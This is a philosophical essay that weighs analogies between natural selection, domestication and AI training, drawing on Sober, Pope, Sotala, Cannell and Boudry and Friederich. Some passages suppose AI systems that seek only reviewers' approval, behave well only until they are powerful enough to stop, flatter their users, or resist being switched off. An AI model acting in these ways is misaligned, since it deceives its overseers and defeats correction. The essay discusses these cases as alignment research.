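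Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini drew a more drastic conclusion in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, arguing that if two traits always occur together, there cannot be selection for one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, agrees that one of two perfectly correlated traits will spread exactly when the other does. But there is still a fact about which trait causes both to spread. An experimenter could test for it by muffling a heart's sound without stopping it from pumping and seeing whether the animal suffers, or by disabling one of two genes that always occur together.

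The same thing can happen when people train an AI. Suppose a company trains an assistant to give answers its reviewers approve of. An assistant that wants to help the reviewers will score well. An assistant that wants only their approval will score just as well, as long as they approve only helpful answers. Both assistants give the same answers, and the score depends only on the answers, so it cannot favour either goal.

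In the toy, the colour at the bottom depends on which small balls were in the cylinder to start with. Similarly, the goal that training produces depends on which goals a system is likely to form, given its design, data and initial weights. These factors could favour the goal people chose or a different one, and the filter argument alone does not show which.

Natural selection had almost no chance of producing a conscious desire to spread genes, since no animal had the concept. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing does have some concept of helping people, so its developers start from a better position. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that understanding friendliness is not the same as being friendly. In another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. That's right, but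 a system can hardly adopt a goal it cannot represent, and AI developers no longer face that obstacle.

Developers can also separate the two traits, as Sober's experimenter does. They can look for cases in which reviewers would approve of a wrong answer, and lower the assistant's score for giving it. This penalizes an assistant whose only goal is approval, but not one that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop, because nobody can safely give an assistant that much power as a test. The argument from evolution is strongest in cases like this, where developers cannot safely run the test that would distinguish a good goal from a bad one.

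A further complication arose when philosophers used Sober's distinction to work out what animals' mental states are about. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, which in its pond are nearly always flies, so it could be after flies or after small dark things. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, notes that the usual answer appeals to what there was selection for, and that Goode and Griffiths seriously challenged it. They worried that both descriptions may be correct at different levels. If so, knowing exactly which behaviour training favoured might still not tell us what an AI is after.

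### Pope on learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the comparison with evolution should carry no weight. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect one often point out that human abilities also increased suddenly, in too short a time for our genes to change much.

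Pope answers that evolution shaped how brains learn, while the contents of a mind come mostly from learning during life. A child wants ice cream only after eating some and enjoying it. If desires form this way, training an AI corresponds to a brain's learning during life, and the developers' program corresponds to the genome. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* draws the same comparison, with engineers in the place of evolution. On this view, contraception shows only that genes loosely control what brains learn, which is unsurprising because genes never adjust a desire directly.

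Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the species once. In most animals, everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies. Human culture passes some of it on, and Pope calculates that if even one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture began to preserve some of the learning that had nearly all been lost before.

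To repeat this, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the training process, leave human values out of what it learns from, give it billions of times more computing power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers couldn't conclude from its record that their own cars might explode, because the landmines cause the explosions, not a general tendency of cars to explode.

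Pope is persuasive about the two-level process, but AI abilities may improve suddenly in other ways. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that AIs contributing to AI research, as they now do, closely resemble humans passing on what they have learned. Pope himself lists such research as a possible cause of rapid progress, but he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one, with chances to experiment along the way.

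Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent adjusts a mind much more directly than natural selection does, but they think this makes matters worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to produce a whole brain, so selection had to rely on simple tricks. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good friends, and the simplest way to build a creature that seems to be a good friend may be to build one that is. A genome has no room for complete instructions on how to lie. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, so it can store a great many separate patterns of behaviour and has less need to produce a mind that is actually friendly.

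They explain empathy in a similar way. An early human could predict other people by using its own brain as a model of theirs, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no body like ours and did not start with a brain like ours, so it must learn about people as something foreign to it.

Both stories give reasons to doubt that AIs will become kind in the way we did, but they don't show that AIs won't become kind in some other way. A system with enough capacity to store a complete guide to lying could instead store a detailed and accurate idea of what people want, and we can't predict from its capacity which of these training will produce.

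Pope's comparison is not entirely reassuring either. Many people know that heroin would feel wonderful but refuse to take it, because they learned to care about other things first. So learning within a lifetime can also leave a gap between the reward signal that shapes a mind and what that mind wants. This gap looks smaller than the one between selection for fitness and people's use of contraception, since most people want the food and company they have enjoyed.

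### Sotala on whether fitness is a target

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution had no constant aim for us to depart from. In one of his examples, a strain of bacteria that makes both a toxin and its antidote does well among neighbours that have no defence. Once all its neighbours have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and once the toxin is gone, so does making the antidote. Selection has then favoured opposite traits at different times. "Fitness" describes how well each trait did at the time, so it would be odd to say that the bacteria had been straying from it.

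Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. Its training rewarded winning throughout, so everything it learned served that goal. A commenter objected that the tactics that win a game depend on the opponent, much as the traits that help an animal reproduce depend on its surroundings. Sotala answered that winning positions in Go still look much alike. Evolution, by contrast, gave people a mixture of motives, and some, such as wanting children, lead to reproduction far more directly than others, such as wanting to make art.

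Soares had already considered this kind of objection. He agrees that evolution can't want anything, but denies that this helps, because a powerful AI might likewise decide that humans have no coherent wishes for it to respect. This is more of a warning than an answer to Sotala, who argues that people can give an AI a much steadier aim than evolution ever gave an animal, not that a vague aim is safe.

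The critic's reply seems better to me than Soares's, because it does without a target altogether.

People evolved certain drives in surroundings where those drives reliably led to children. Those drives persisted when the surroundings changed, and they now lead to fewer children. Similarly, an AI's drives could lead to good behaviour in training but do so less reliably in new surroundings, whether or not evolution or training had a constant aim.

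Sotala accepts this version. He distinguishes a weak claim, that an AI's behaviour may diverge from what its makers intended by some unknown amount, from a strong claim, that it will by default diverge by a catastrophic amount. He thinks many statements of the argument shift from the weak claim to the strong one.

The critic thought the weak claim was alarming enough, because abstract drives can produce entirely new behaviour. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then people who were curious, afraid of death and concerned for others learned how diseases work and, very quickly by evolutionary standards, eradicated smallpox. Sotala replied that our distant ancestors would cheer the doctors if they heard about this. New behaviour that comes from old drives need not horrify people who knew only the old behaviour. If an AI extended its drives into new situations as we extended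 our hatred of disease, we might well be pleased.

### Whether human beings are a success by evolution's measure

Jacob Cannell uses the same example to argue the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of a species' genes. He thinks some individuals' use of contraception is a detail, since only the total matters. People have had forms of contraception for at least 5,000 years, and the population still grew.

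Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to break free of evolution's control, some species should have become intelligent enough to stop reproducing and died out, and we might find the ruins of their cities. We have found none. The missing ruins would be better evidence if we had reason to think that many species had become intelligent enough to build cities, but we know of none besides humans.

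Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that Cannell had the wrong measure. Evolution promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One example in the discussion was a gene that helps its carriers a little but harms the whole species. As an illustration, suppose that carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but that as the gene spreads, it reduces every member's offspring by up to 10%. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers still grows by 5% a generation, because the reduction affects both equally. Once every animal carries the gene, each leaves 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many offspring as before. A population that had been just replacing itself now shrinks by 5.5% a generation.

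Another commenter thought this measure must be wrong, since a gene that reduced a species from a million animals to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Cannell replied that a harmful gene can fail in the long run by spreading too well, so selection also acts on larger groups and favours defences against such genes. Benson-Tilsen granted that selection between species happens, but argued that selection within them is far stronger.

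The stronger objection is that Cannell chose his measure after seeing the result. If we define a search's target as whatever it produced, every search succeeds. Cannell insisted that the choice hardly matters, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. That may be true of the species, but Benson-Tilsen's complaint concerns individuals, who could make their genes more common than they do, often know it, and choose not to.

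Cannell is right that results matter more than motives. If an AI brought about everything people hoped for, few would mind that it had been aiming at something else. But humans' reproductive success so far may not last. Much of the growth in population came from falling death rates, and families became smaller as people gained more control over their lives. One commenter argued that selection will correct this, since groups that have more children will make up more of the population. Another replied that culture changes faster than genes, so the correction may never catch up. It could take several generations to find out who is right, and developers who had built a dangerous AI could not wait that long.

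Katja Grace argues more broadly in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that selection fundamentally favours whatever continues to exist, and that genes are only one way to do so. She adds that most of us would like humanity to survive and spread, and that we might even settle the galaxy. On this view, we are surprisingly close to what selection favours, even if our descendants have no DNA.

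A commenter answered that people unsurprisingly want survival and expansion because both are useful for almost any goal, which is instrumental convergence again. The commenter would be much more hopeful about AI if its makers only wanted it to pursue something it would find useful anyway. But they want it to care about human welfare, which is not useful for most other goals. This answer seriously weakens Cannell's case as well as Grace's. Humans may have multiplied mainly because staying alive and gaining resources helped them get other things they wanted. If so, their growth is little evidence about whether training would give an AI a less useful aim.

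### What a single case can show

Human evolution shows that a process can favour one result for a very long time and still produce minds that do not value it. This is a problem for the view that training a system toward an aim is bound to give it that aim. But human evolution does not show how often this happens, or how far the minds will stray from that result, because we have only one technological species and one history of how it arose.

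Yudkowsky and Soares's own account of human evolution makes it harder to generalise from that history to AI training. They write that evolution would almost certainly not give the same results if it started again from the jellyfish, and that replacing natural selection with gradient descent would change the outcome even more. If the details matter that much, human beings are a poor guide to what AI training will produce, including how far the result will differ from what developers intend.

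One possible reply is that this dependence on details is itself the worry. *Human Values Are Contingent* points out that people differ widely in what they value, which would be a bad sign in an engineering method, since engineers need the same result every time. It is fair to demand that repeatability of anyone who wants to build a superintelligence. But developers can measure how repeatable AI training is, and how closely its results match what they chose, by training more models, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of primates.

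## The view that selection removes traits and does not create them

Petillo and Ellen expect selection to push machines toward conditions that would kill us, and Yudkowsky and Soares think selection shaped human desires. On the negative-constraint view, selection can do neither, because it only removes traits. For example, mutation and wing development made the dark moths dark, and birds only ate some of the pale ones.

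Many biologists and philosophers hold some version of this view. Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, argue that it underrates selection, but observe that it leaves room for other sources of bodily form, such as self-organisation and the limits on what an embryo can grow into. A six-legged horse might outrun all the others, but selection cannot favour it if no embryo ever begins to grow a third pair of legs.

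If selection can only remove traits that other processes supply, whoever runs those processes has a large say in which traits remain. This is the most attractive part of the view for anyone who hopes to control AI, because people design and train AI systems, whereas nobody chooses a moth's mutations.

### Sober's classroom

The best-known argument for a limit on what selection explains comes from Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection*. In his example, which Martínez and Moya retell, every child in a classroom reads at third-grade level. We could explain this by describing how each child learned to read, or by pointing out that the school tested children and admitted only those who read at that level. The test explains why the room is full of readers, but not why any particular child can read, since that child could read before taking the test and still could if the school had turned them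 away.

Sober thinks natural selection explains things the way the test does. It can explain why a trait is common, and why a particular organism survived or had many offspring. But "natural selection does not explain why I have an opposable thumb," he writes. In his view, inheritance and development explain why an organism has the trait.

One might object that selection greatly affected whether you would exist, while the test had no effect on whether the girl would. Your ancestors survived partly because of their thumbs. Without selection for thumbs you would probably not exist, so selection seems to help explain why you have them. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) rejects Sober's conclusion but shows that the reasoning behind this objection also leads to a false one. If your ancestors also survived partly because they had an appendix, the same reasoning would imply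 that selection for the appendix helps explain your thumbs.

Sober argues that explaining why something exists is different from explaining why it is one way rather than another. His sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. When we ask about your thumbs, we want the second kind of explanation, of why you have them rather than lack them.

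Sober then considers what would have happened if selection had worked differently. Suppose each organism has only one parent and inherits from it one of two traits, G or B. Selection favours G, so a G parent has two offspring, both G, while a B parent dies without offspring. If selection against B had been weaker, the B parent might have had offspring too, but the G parent's offspring would still have been G. If selection had acted against G, those two offspring might never have been born. No change in selection alone would have made those same offspring B, so Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why they are G rather than B.

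### Whether an organism could have had other parents

Joel Pust noticed a gap in this argument. If the G parent had died and the B parent had bred, the same two offspring might have been born to the B parent and been B. To rule this out, Sober has to assume that an organism could not have had different parents. Philosophers call this assumption origin essentialism and associate it with Saul Kripke. It is fairly intuitive. Most people would say that if your parents had never met, and your mother had had a child with someone else on the day you were born, that child wouldn't have been you.

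Karen Neander suggested that traits that depend on many genes might be an exception to this argument. Denis Walsh argued that they are not, because changing only the selection would not have changed the individual's own genes.

Mohan Matthen was less willing to grant the assumption about parents. *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson, 2015) describes Matthen's example, in which selection changes which mates are available. A female mates with one male and has an offspring with a certain trait. If selection had been different, she would have mated with another male and had an offspring without the trait. Matthen asked what entitles Sober to call these two different offspring. If they are the same individual, selection explains why it has the trait.

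### Birch's attack and two replies

Birch grants the assumption about parents for the sake of argument. He criticizes the test that Sober, Walsh and Pust all use. Under this test, a cause helps explain why one thing happened rather than another only if changing the cause would have made the other thing happen.

He imagines trying to get from London to Paris by train when fallen leaves block the track at the London end and a drivers' strike has stopped the trains at the Paris end. Neither clearing the leaves alone nor ending the strike alone would have got him to Paris. The test implies that neither explains why he is stuck in London, though surely both do.

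Birch thinks the test fails for moths as well. Suppose birds eat every pale moth before it can breed, and we want to know why a particular moth is dark rather than pale. The obvious answer is that its parents had the gene for dark wings. But if they'd had the gene for pale wings, the birds would have eaten them and this moth would not exist. That change would not have made the moth pale, so by Sober's test the parents' gene doesn't explain its colour. Birch finds this absurd and rejects the test.

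Birch replaces it with a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We construct the most plausible story in which the other outcome would have happened, and list what had to be different. Suppose an organism has version A of one gene and version B of another, and that changing either gene alone makes an organism much less fit. For this organism to have ab instead of AB, both genes would have had to mutate in its ancestors, and selection would have had to stop acting against ancestors with only one of the changes. So selection is part of the explanation for why it has AB rather than ab. Birch expects selection to be part of the explanation wherever the intermediate forms between two traits would be unfit, as when we ask why a bat has fur rather than feathers.

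Helgeson replies that Birch must still explain why the ab organism in his story is the same individual as the actual AB one. We can usually ignore such questions. If someone says that they would have been late had they walked to work, we know who would have been late, because we can trace that person back to the moment they chose how to travel. But suppose Helgeson explains his arrival at nine by saying that he woke up that morning instead of dying in the night. To show what would have happened otherwise, he produces imaginary security footage of his colleague Charlotte walking in at half past nine, and says that she is him. Nobody would accept this. When two histories separate generations before an organism is born, we cannot trace its life back to that point, so anyone who thinks selection explains its traits needs another account of what makes it the same organism in both histories.

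Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, also defends Sober, but thinks Helgeson misread Birch, who shares Sober's view of identity. Witteveen's own reply is that we take a moth's existence for granted when we ask why it is dark rather than pale, so cases in which the birds ate its parents are irrelevant. If the moth exists and its parents had the pale gene, it is pale, so the test correctly counts the parents' gene as an explanation. Selection can affect whether the moth exists, but not its colour if it does.

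He gives the example of Rose, who only goes out with people with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but it doesn't explain why her current partner, Thom, has them. His eyes were blue before she met him.

Bence Nanay had argued that selection can help explain why an individual organism has a trait when organisms compete for limited resources. If food is scarce, an organism's mother may have survived only because her brother, who lacked some useful trait, died. His death then seems to help explain why the organism has the trait. Witteveen again answers that without this death the organism might never have existed, which is different from existing without the trait.

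I think Witteveen is right about the question Sober asked, but few people outside philosophy ask it. Someone who sees a chameleon hatch, climb a tree and catch a fly may well wonder why it is so good at this, but they probably don't care whether that same chameleon could have been bad at it. Helgeson suspects that many of Sober's opponents also want to explain why an organism has a trait, without asking why that same organism doesn't have a different one. If so, the two sides may not disagree. Sober can still say that if selection had gone differently, different animals would have been in that tree, and they might have been bad at catching flies.

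### Cumulative selection

Neander mainly argues that selection affects which variants arise, because each round starts from the result of the last. Martínez and Moya adapt one of her examples. A box contains sixteen balls, eight of them with numbers that match eight holes in the bottom. Spinning the box drops balls into the holes.

Suppose each spin puts a random ball in each hole. If we start afresh each time, the chance that all eight match is about one in 519 million. But if a ball that lands in its own hole stays there while we spin the rest again, all eight holes will have the right balls after fewer than 30 spins on average.

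Heredity preserves the results of selection in a similar way. Neander imagines three versions of a gene, G1, G2 and G3, each slightly better for survival than the one before. G2 can easily mutate into G3, but G1 cannot. If nearly every animal has G1, G3 will hardly ever arise. Once selection has made G2 common, many more copies of it could mutate into G3. Selection hasn't caused any particular mutation, but it has made G3 much more likely to arise.

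The effect can be very large for a longer sequence of mutations. Suppose a new ability requires ten mutations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening at any birth, and the population has a million members with one parent each. The chance that all ten mutations happen at a single birth is one in 10⁶⁰.

Mutations can build up over many births without selection, so it would be unfair to compare selection with that figure. After 3,000 generations, an individual has about a 0.3% chance of having inherited any given one of the ten mutations, but still only about a 6 in 10²⁶ chance of having all ten.

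Now suppose that the mutations help in a certain order, and that each one lets its carriers leave 10% more offspring than those who have only the earlier ones. The first mutation arises about once a generation. Most new mutants leave no lasting descendants, through bad luck, but about one in six does, so the first success takes roughly six generations. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 10% a generation, and takes about 290 generations to go from one in a million to a million to one. By then almost every birth is a chance for the second mutation to join the first. Ten rounds take about 3,000 generations. Without selection, the combination had almost no chance of appearing in that time.

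This works only if each mutation is useful when it arises. If the first nine did nothing without the tenth, selection would not make any of them common, and the chance would go back to about 6 in 10²⁶. The chance would be even smaller if the first nine were harmful until all ten were present.

Someone who holds the negative view can accept all this. In every generation, mutation still produces the variants and selection removes some of them. But what selection removes in one generation affects what mutation is likely to produce in the next. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that selection "channels" mutation and recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations, toward a better fit with the environment. Martínez and Moya adopt his word. They accept Sober's point that selection explains how common traits are, and also think selection is creative.

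Helgeson also rejects the idea that selection only removes traits, and he doesn't think Sober's argument depends on it. So the argument about thumbs doesn't show that selection creates nothing.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "creative". In *The Creativity of Natural Selection and the Creativity of Organisms*, Welch (2023) says that traditional theory gives selection a special role because selection explains why adaptations seem to have a purpose and helps predict what that purpose will be. Other factors can be creative in a different sense, by speeding up adaptation or making some adaptations more likely than others. For example, the way embryos develop may explain why no horse has six legs, while selection explains why horses' four legs are so good for running.

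### Okasha's doubts about optimisation

A process could build complicated things without making them as good as possible. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha questions the claim, often made by biologists, that selection maximises fitness. In the chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, he considers Sewall Wright's picture of a landscape where height represents fitness and selection moves a population uphill. He points out that populations climb only under particular conditions, and usually not by the steepest route. He thinks it is misleading to treat selection as choosing a way to reach a goal.

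The gene with two versions, A and a, shows two of the limits. When the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa were 1, 1.2 and 0.6, the share of A settled at 75% and the average fitness of newborns was 1.05. Aa was the fittest type, but only 37.5% of newborns were Aa, because two Aa parents also produce AA and aa offspring.

If we change the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa to 1, 0.8 and 0.9, AA becomes the fittest type. Yet if A starts at less than a third of all copies of the gene, selection removes it, because when A is rare, nearly every copy is in an Aa individual, the least fit type. The population then ends up at a fitness of 0.9, although it would have reached 1 if A had started at more than a third.

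Okasha thinks R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" shows only a weak sense in which selection optimises. The theorem is, roughly, that selection's own contribution to average fitness, through changes in how common genes are, is never negative. Average fitness may still fall because of other changes that happen at the same time, such as tougher competition, which the theorem leaves out.

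The problem is worse when a trait's value depends on how many others have it. According to *Formal Darwinism*, selection then typically fails to maximise average fitness and is unlikely to maximise anything closely related to fitness. Okasha also discusses models in which selection produces well-adapted organisms, but a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that these models make restrictive assumptions that don't always hold.

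These doubts support the negative-constraint reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. If selection doesn't reliably maximise anything, it is harder to argue that evolution had one aim from which humans departed. The doubts are less useful against Petillo and Ellen, whose argument needs selection to have a direction but not a goal. For example, when A starts below a third, we can predict that selection will remove it, even though this leaves the population worse off than it could have been.

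### From negative selection to control of AI

No published author seems to argue all the way from the claim that selection only removes traits to the conclusion that people can control AI. The philosophers who defend Sober are writing about explanation in biology. Sotala comes closer, since he denies that evolution had a constant target and thinks people can give AI training a steadier one, but his argument doesn't depend on the claim that selection only removes traits.

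Let V be the set of traits with which an AI system can survive, and P the set of traits that people prefer it to have. The argument would then be:

1. Selection removes systems whose traits are outside V and favours none of those inside it.
2. Some traits are in both V and P.
3. People can give AI systems traits that are in both, and can keep them there.
4. So people can control AI systems despite selection.

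The philosophical dispute is relevant at most to premise 1. Even if that premise is true, the other two may be false.

Premise 2 is false if nothing people prefer can survive. Suppose customers abandon any assistant that takes more than a second to answer, and that checking an answer properly takes three seconds. This pure filter doesn't create assistants or favour one fast assistant over another. But it removes every assistant that checks its answers properly, so developers who want checked answers can't have them unless they find a faster way of checking or persuade customers to wait. Either might work, but the fact that selection is negative doesn't help them do either.

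Even if V and P overlap, the overlap may be small. Suppose 30% of possible designs can survive, 1% are acceptable to people, and the two properties are independent. Then only 1% of the designs that can survive are acceptable. A developer who can recognise an acceptable design will have to examine about a hundred of these on average to find one, while a developer who can't, and picks at random, has a 1% chance of success. Ellen's point that machines can survive in many conditions that would kill us is a worry of this kind.

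Premise 3 requires people to be able to reach the overlap. Suppose a company wants to replace its AI, which is hard for outsiders to inspect, with a design that is easy to inspect. Either design would keep its customers, but a half-finished version of the new one would be so slow that customers would leave. If every intermediate version has to survive in the market, the company is stuck with the old design, much as the population with too few copies of A was stuck.

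Natural selection can't protect a bad intermediate form of a moth, even if a later form would be good. A company can protect a half-finished product by keeping it in the laboratory, where it doesn't have to compete, until it is ready. But the company needs enough money to wait, and rivals may take its customers in the meantime.

Keeping a trait can also be difficult, because selection neither removes nor repairs a trait that makes no difference to survival or reproduction. Welch quotes Darwin's remark that it was hard to see how useless eyes could harm animals that live in darkness. If cave fish lose nothing by having eyes, mutations that damage the eyes can accumulate, because fish that see badly do as well as the others. Welch notes that eyes may be harmful, since they use energy and can become infected, in which case selection may have actively removed them. The fish could lose their eyes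 either way. Similarly, if an AI system kept changing and honesty made no difference to whether it survived, people would still have to find and repair the changes that made it less honest.

Even if Premise 1 is false, control may still be possible. Cumulative selection is creative in Neander's sense, but in the box of balls, whoever numbered the holes determined the result. If we number them differently, the same procedure will produce a different arrangement just as quickly. Cumulative selection helps the person who numbers the holes, because getting the arrangement in a single spin would take about 519 million attempts on average.

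Gradient descent is cumulative too, because each small adjustment starts from the result of the last one. Developers can direct this creative process by choosing how to score the model, and they may need such a process to reach a design they could not have written by hand. They still may not get what they want, because the score may be a poor measure of it. Petillo and Ellen worry about a different situation, in which selection acts on machines that maintain themselves and no person decides what counts as success.

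Sober's classroom example helps show why his question about individuals can't settle the question about control. Suppose a company trains many models and releases only those that pass a safety test. The test explains why all the released models passed, but not why any particular model behaves well. Training is more like teaching a child to read, because the same network exists throughout. We can therefore ask how that network would have turned out if the developers had scored it differently, without the identity problem that Helgeson raises for organisms. It would probably have had different traits, so even by Sober's standard, the score helps explain why the model behaves as it does.

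Witteveen would presumably call training a kind of development, not selection. He says something similar about an example from Tim Lewens, in which an organism develops a trait only if enough of its neighbours have it, and selection keeps that trait common. Selection then affects how each organism develops, but Witteveen thinks it is still development that explains the individual's trait.

AI systems could resemble Lewens's organisms if they learn from one another. Suppose users prefer assistants that flatter them, so flattering assistants become common and write much of the text that developers use to train the next models. Those models may then learn to flatter too. Whether we say that selection or development explains why a particular model flatters its users, developers need to change either what users reward or what the models learn from.

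Explaining a trait is different from getting the trait we want. Bad teaching can explain why a pupil reads badly, and a school that only tests children for admission can still fill its classrooms with good readers if enough children have learned to read elsewhere and the test is hard to cheat.

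## The view that people can direct selection, as in domestication

For thousands of years people have decided which dogs, cattle and crop plants get to reproduce. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI developers are in much the same position. In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, they accept Hendrycks's claim that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that selection will therefore make the systems selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made most of them friendly.

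This reply is consistent with selection being strong and doing more than removing traits. A breeder relies on selection being strong enough to change a population, and claims only to choose the direction of the change.

### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and a process can meet them to a greater or lesser degree. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a space whose dimensions are different ways of being more or less Darwinian. They include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as a trait changes, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Moths in a wood are close to fully Darwinian. Empires are far from it, since some outgrow others but none has offspring. Most computer viruses are also far from it, since they copy themselves without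 mutating.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also some way from that corner. New variants of animals come from random errors in copying DNA and from the reshuffling of genes. Computers make very few errors when they copy files, so the differences between AI systems may come mainly from changes designers make on purpose. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say which source of variation he expects to matter most.

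Lineages of AI systems also mix. A moth gets its genes from its parents, but an AI company can borrow an idea from any rival that publishes it. Boudry and Friederich think this much mixing weakens selection. AI systems can also change in larger steps than animals, which mostly change through small genetic variations, because engineers can throw out a design and start again.

They consider the foresight of whatever does the selecting to be the most important dimension. Birds eat pale moths without intending to darken the population, but engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it and can decide which results to keep.

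Only this last difference offers much reassurance about control, because a process can be un-Darwinian and still escape the control of the people who started it. Borrowing between companies could spread a harmful trait as easily as a useful one, much as gene transfer between bacteria helps antibiotic resistance spread. Deliberate changes and large steps speed up evolution in whatever direction it is going.

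Boudry and Friederich use the role of foresight in selection to accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that selection acts on AI, but then relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody is choosing, to show that selection produces selfishness.

### Who controls reproduction

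An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many house cats don't meet this test, because they choose their own mates. Biologists still argue about the definition, and Spengler and Oliveira (2025), in *Invited reply*, answer critics of two recent attempts to settle on one. Control of reproduction is the part of the definition that matters here.

Boudry and Friederich say AI systems pass this test easily. People decided what to train and what to release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

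Human choices currently favour AI systems that are helpful and inoffensive. If a chatbot encourages suicide, its maker rushes to change it. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection through human choice can favour docility, even in a competitive market.

Boudry and Friederich concede that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, much as people have bred some dogs to fight. They also concede that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a contest would probably produce machines that resist being switched off.

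In a popular summary of Boudry and Friederich's paper, Boudry admits that domestication has never removed an animal's wish to stay alive. Pigs and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse after thousands of years of breeding. He thinks this should be less of a problem with AI because it has no wild ancestors from which to inherit such an instinct. But an AI might acquire something similar through instrumental convergence, which the paper sets aside.

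### What breeding experiments achieved

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. Every month until a pup was six or seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team bred the tamest foxes, in later years no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept the animals' contact with people brief, so that tameness would depend mainly on genes.

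By the sixth generation some pups were whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters, and the team put them in a new top grade, the "elite". Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70–80% by the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations. The institute also bred a separate line for aggression toward people and got very aggressive foxes, so in both lines the breeders determined where selection led.

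The breeders steered the foxes successfully but didn't achieve precise control. After forty years of severe selection, at least a fifth still fell short of the top grade. A developer who wants an assistant to lie in fewer than one conversation in ten thousand needs much tighter control. Developers do have one large advantage over fox breeders in that they can copy their best model exactly, while every fox pup is a new mixture of its parents' genes.

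An experiment on maize has lasted much longer. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, of the University of Illinois, took 163 ears of one variety, which averaged 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein. He started one line from the ears with the most oil and another from those with the least, and did the same for protein. His successors have repeated the selection ever since. John Dudley and Robert Lambert reported in a 2004 review that after 100 generations the high-oil line had reached about 20% oil and the low-oil line had almost none. The high-protein line had reached about 30% protein and the low-protein line had fallen to about 5%.

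The high lines ended up with far more oil or protein than any ear Hopkins had started with, as one would expect if selection is cumulative. After 48 generations, the researchers began selecting some plants from each line in the opposite direction. The oil and protein levels moved back, so half a century of selection had not used up the variation needed to reverse the change.

### Correlated response

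The high-oil and high-protein plants yield much less grain than commercial maize. Inbreeding probably explains part of this, but the low yield is also a correlated response, a change in a trait that nobody selected for. Correlated responses happen because some genes affect more than one trait, or because genes for different traits are close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together.

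Let x be the trait that breeders select and y another trait. Over a generation or so,

change in y = b × change in x

where b is the genetic covariance of the two traits divided by the genetic variance of x. Suppose that foxes whose genes make them one point tamer also tend to have genes that make them 50 grams lighter. If breeders raise average tameness by ten points, the foxes will become about 500 grams lighter, though nobody weighed them. The estimate becomes less reliable over many generations, because selection changes how common the genes are, and b changes with them.

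Trut reported several such changes. About 12% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes, and about 9% had tails that rolled into a circle, compared with 0.8%. The tame foxes' stress hormone levels also fell. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed part of this account in 2020. They traced the founding foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already produced tame and spotted animals, so selection for tameness may not have created the patches.

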